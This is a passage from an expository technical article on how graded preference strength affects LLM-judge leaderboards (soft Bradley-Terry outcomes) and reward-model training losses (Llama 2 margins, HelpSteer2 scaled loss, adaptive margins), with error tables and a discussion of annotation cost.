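The same idea can be applied to a whole leaderboard. A Bradley-Terry fit normally uses hard outcomes of 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) replaced them with soft outcomes, which can take any value between 0 and 1.

They had eight language models each judge about 25,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena on which people had already voted. The judges scored both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, in both orders. If s is the average lead of answer A over answer B, the soft outcome is

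P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + exp(-βs))

The number β measures how strongly a judge's scores predict human votes, and the program estimates it from those votes. For the judge Qwen3-32B, β was 0.50, so a one-point lead counted as 0.62 of a win and a four-point lead as 0.88.

For each of 55 models, Kargi and Salinas estimated β without the human votes on that model, then compared the model's rating from the judge with its rating from people. Averaged over the eight judges, the mean error was 45.9 Elo points with hard outcomes and 17.9 with soft ones. If two models are equal, an error of 46 points gives one of them a predicted win rate of 57 per cent, and an error of 18 points gives it 53 per cent.

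The order of the models stayed almost the same. The rank correlation with the human leaderboard changed by -0.011 to 0.012, depending on the judge. Hard outcomes had already put the models in nearly the right order, but too far apart.

Suppose people prefer the stronger of two models in 65 per cent of comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of 108 Elo points. A judge that picks the stronger model in 80 per cent of comparisons puts the gap at 241 points. If every win instead counts as 0.75 and every loss as 0.25, however large the judge's score difference was, the judge's 80 per cent becomes 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 65 per cent, and its estimate of the gap falls to 108 points.

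Kargi and Salinas tested constant values like this to find out how much of the gain came from the score differences:

| Value of every win | Mean error in Elo points |
|---|---|
| 1 (hard outcomes) | 45.8 |
| 0.95 | 35.4 |
| 0.85 | 19.5 |
| 0.75 | 17.5 |
| 0.65 | 27.0 |
| 0.55 | 40.9 |
| Depends on the score difference | 17.8 |

Almost all of the gain came from using soft outcomes, and the strength of each preference added nothing on average. The calibrated values did better than a constant 0.75 for three of the eight judges and worse for five.

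Kargi and Salinas point out that they chose 0.75 after seeing the errors, which nobody could do for a new model without human votes. But judges and human voters agreed 72 to 78 per cent of the time when both picked a winner. An evaluator could have chosen a value near 0.75 from that agreement rate alone.

Xu and colleagues' proof that binarising helps assumes that large margins are equally common whether two models are close or far apart. They did not check this assumption, and it is false for the judges in this study. The median score difference was 0.61 points between two models from the top quarter of the leaderboard, and 1.54 between one from the top quarter and one from the bottom quarter. Where both the judges and the human voters picked a winner, their agreement also rose with the score difference, from 53 per cent for the smallest differences to 85 per cent for those above four points.

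These findings are consistent. Score differences carry information, but with thousands of comparisons, wins and losses alone already rank the models well. Preference strength could help more in a small evaluation or between models that are nearly tied.

Using preference strength can also make a ranking worse when a judge measures it badly. On ComparIA, a French-language arena, the score differences of two Qwen judges only weakly predicted how people voted, and β fell to 0.13 and 0.14. Soft outcomes reduced Qwen3.5-27B's mean error from 82.9 to 47.8 Elo points, but its rank correlation with the human leaderboard fell from 0.845 to 0.660. Moving all the ratings closer together can lower the average error while making the order worse, so Elo error is a poor guide to ranking quality.

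A finer scoring scale did not help either. Three judges rescored 5,000 comparisons, once from 0 to 5 and once from 0 to 100. With soft outcomes, errors were 1.4 to 2.2 points higher on the 0-to-100 scale. However, each lead was an average over six criteria, so even the 0-to-5 scale allowed many different values.

### Margins in Llama 2's reward model

The most direct comparisons of ways to use strength labels come from training. Developers adjust a reward model until the answer people preferred scores higher. If g is the preferred answer's lead, the usual Bradley-Terry loss is

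plain loss = -log(1 / (1 + exp(-g)))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and approaches zero as the lead grows. It does not use how strongly the annotator preferred the answer.

In 2023, Meta added strength to this loss for Llama 2 by subtracting a margin m from the lead:

margin loss = -log(1 / (1 + exp(-(g - m))))

A preferred answer now needs a lead of m to bring the loss down to 0.69. Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four strengths of preference, from strongest to weakest, and a smaller set of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. It then measured how often each reward model picked the answer that people had found more helpful:

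| Strength of the human preference | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| Average | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The gain was half a percentage point on average and at most 1.6 points on the strongest preferences. Large margins made the model slightly worse on the weakest preferences. Large margins also pushed the reward scores towards two extremes, which Meta saw as a possible problem for later training.

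Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because its improvements diminished at larger scale, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The book also says that converting preferences to binary labels is the most common practice and that no method of using preference strength has become standard.

### Plain, margin and scaled losses compared

A margin assumes a distance between grades, since it requires a particular lead for each one. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, proposed multiplying the loss instead:

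scaled loss = m × plain loss

Here m is 1 for a slight preference, 2 for a moderate one and 3 for a strong one. Multiplying a pair's loss by 3 adds as much to the total as including the pair three times, and the paper describes scaling as repeated sampling. Arena-Hard's scoring program repeats large verdicts in the same way.

The losses treat a strong preference differently depending on how wrong the model is:

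| Lead of the preferred answer | Plain | Margin of 3 | Scaled by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| -1 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| -3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin loss still penalises the model substantially when it picks the right answer by too small a margin. The scaled loss penalises the model only mildly in that case, and most heavily when it confidently picks the wrong answer.

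Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared the three losses by using each to train Llama 3.1 70B as a reward model on the same 6,766 pairs. They trained the reward models both from scratch and from an existing model that predicted helpfulness ratings. They also used each loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model.

| Loss | RewardBench, from scratch | RewardBench, from the helpfulness model | Arena-Hard score after DPO |
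|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 | 52.8 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 | 52.6 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 | 52.9 |

The evidence for scaling is weaker than its first place in every column suggests. If we treat RewardBench's pairs as a random sample, each overall score has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points, so a lead of 1.0 or 1.2 could be partly chance. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench scores to choose which saved version of each model to report. When models were trained from scratch, the plain loss did best on reasoning, with 97.9 per cent against 96.0 for the scaled loss. The three Arena-Hard scores are practically identical, with margins of error of nearly three points, and all are below the chatbot's score of 55.7 before this training.

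Label quality mattered about as much as the loss function. The annotators' raw grades had a weighted kappa of only 0.489. As in HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept the three closest grades for each pair and dropped pairs with wide disagreement. They also dropped pairs whose average grade rounded to zero. These steps raised the kappa to 0.878. Restoring the pairs with wide disagreement lowered the best scaled model's score from 93.7 to 92.7, and using every annotator's grade lowered it further to 92.3.

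Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that scaling may work partly because slight preferences contain more mistakes. This is consistent with Yorke's finding that weak preferences changed more often on a rerun. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, since nobody compared the error rates of the three grades.

### Newer ways to use strength in training

Later work has tried to avoid choosing the numbers by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues learn thresholds instead, and these usually beat fixed weights. They criticise margins and scaling for having no model of how people assign grades. They make the same criticism of a third method, which turns grades into fixed probabilities, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest. These probabilities play the same role as Kargi and Salinas's soft outcomes, but the developer picks them instead of estimating them from votes.

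*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) replaces grades with judgements of which of two preferences is stronger. If answer A beats B by more than C beats D, the model's current lead for C over D becomes the margin that A needs over B. Two annotators can agree on which preference is stronger even if one uses "much better" freely and the other hardly ever uses it.

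Experiments on Llama 3.2 3B tested the idea with preferences whose strengths came from language models' scores. In one version, every preference appeared equally often as the stronger of the two. This version was about 8 percentage points better at identifying preferred answers than the best of the alternatives, which included a method that used the scores directly. In the other version, strong preferences appeared more often. It was less accurate on individual pairs, but the chatbot trained on it wrote better answers.

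Chittepu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. A model can become more accurate on slight preferences but less accurate on strong ones, and its writing may get worse as a result. When a language model made the comparisons between preferences, only the improvement in writing remained. The experiments didn't test whether people can make such comparisons reliably.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues for cardinal feedback, in which annotators express how much they value the difference between answers. Models trained on this feedback produced answers that people preferred or that scored better on benchmarks. The paper also calls for more work on how to collect such feedback, for example by giving annotators a fixed budget to spend on the answers they want.

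### The cost of a graded verdict

Strength labels are worth collecting from people only if the extra information justifies the extra time, and there is little direct evidence on whether it does. Kargi and Salinas note that people usually give only a win, loss or tie because it makes their work simpler, and that richer or repeated labels cost substantially more. They give no timings. WebGPT comparisons took ten minutes on average, but that covered an entire procedure with references and claims, so it doesn't show how long the grade itself took.

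In the earlier example with normally distributed impressions, binary verdicts needed 1.38 times as many comparisons as verdicts with weights of 1 and 3. Grading would then save time overall if it lengthened each comparison by less than 38 per cent. That seems likely, because most of the work is reading the two answers. But if the graded labels are mostly noise, any extra time is wasted. Comparing two preferences, as Chittepu and colleagues propose, could take longer because the annotator has to consider up to four answers.

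Using five labels instead of two adds practically nothing to the cost of running a language model judge, but it may make the judge less accurate, as Wang, Zhang and Choi found. An evaluator can check for this by having the same judge compare a few hundred pairs with known winners, once with each set of labels.

### Why a training result may not hold for a leaderboard

The scaled loss and Arena-Hard's weights have the same form, but the success of one doesn't necessarily support the other, because the weights have different effects in the two settings. A reward model has billions of adjustable parameters and can, in principle, score the preferred answer higher in every training pair. The weights then affect which pairs influence training most, but they don't force a trade-off between pairs. A leaderboard gives each candidate a single strength, which wins raise and losses lower, so the weights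 directly affect its final value.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also trained their reward models on only one pass through the preference data. A weight of 3 therefore made a single training update larger, whereas a leaderboard program keeps adjusting the strengths until they fit the weighted record as well as possible.

Developers can also discard pairs that evaluators need to keep. Removing disagreements improved the reward models, and Meta trained Llama 3 only on pairs with its two strongest preference grades. If an evaluator dropped the prompts on which judges disagreed or had only a slight preference, the score would measure performance on a different and probably easier set of tasks.

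Finally, the developer of a reward model can try several sets of weights and keep the set that best predicts held-out preferences after training. On a leaderboard, however, the weights are part of the definition of the score, so a higher score under one set of weights is no evidence that those weights are better. To compare weights, an evaluator needs an outside standard, such as human votes on the same models or the ranking from a fresh set of prompts.
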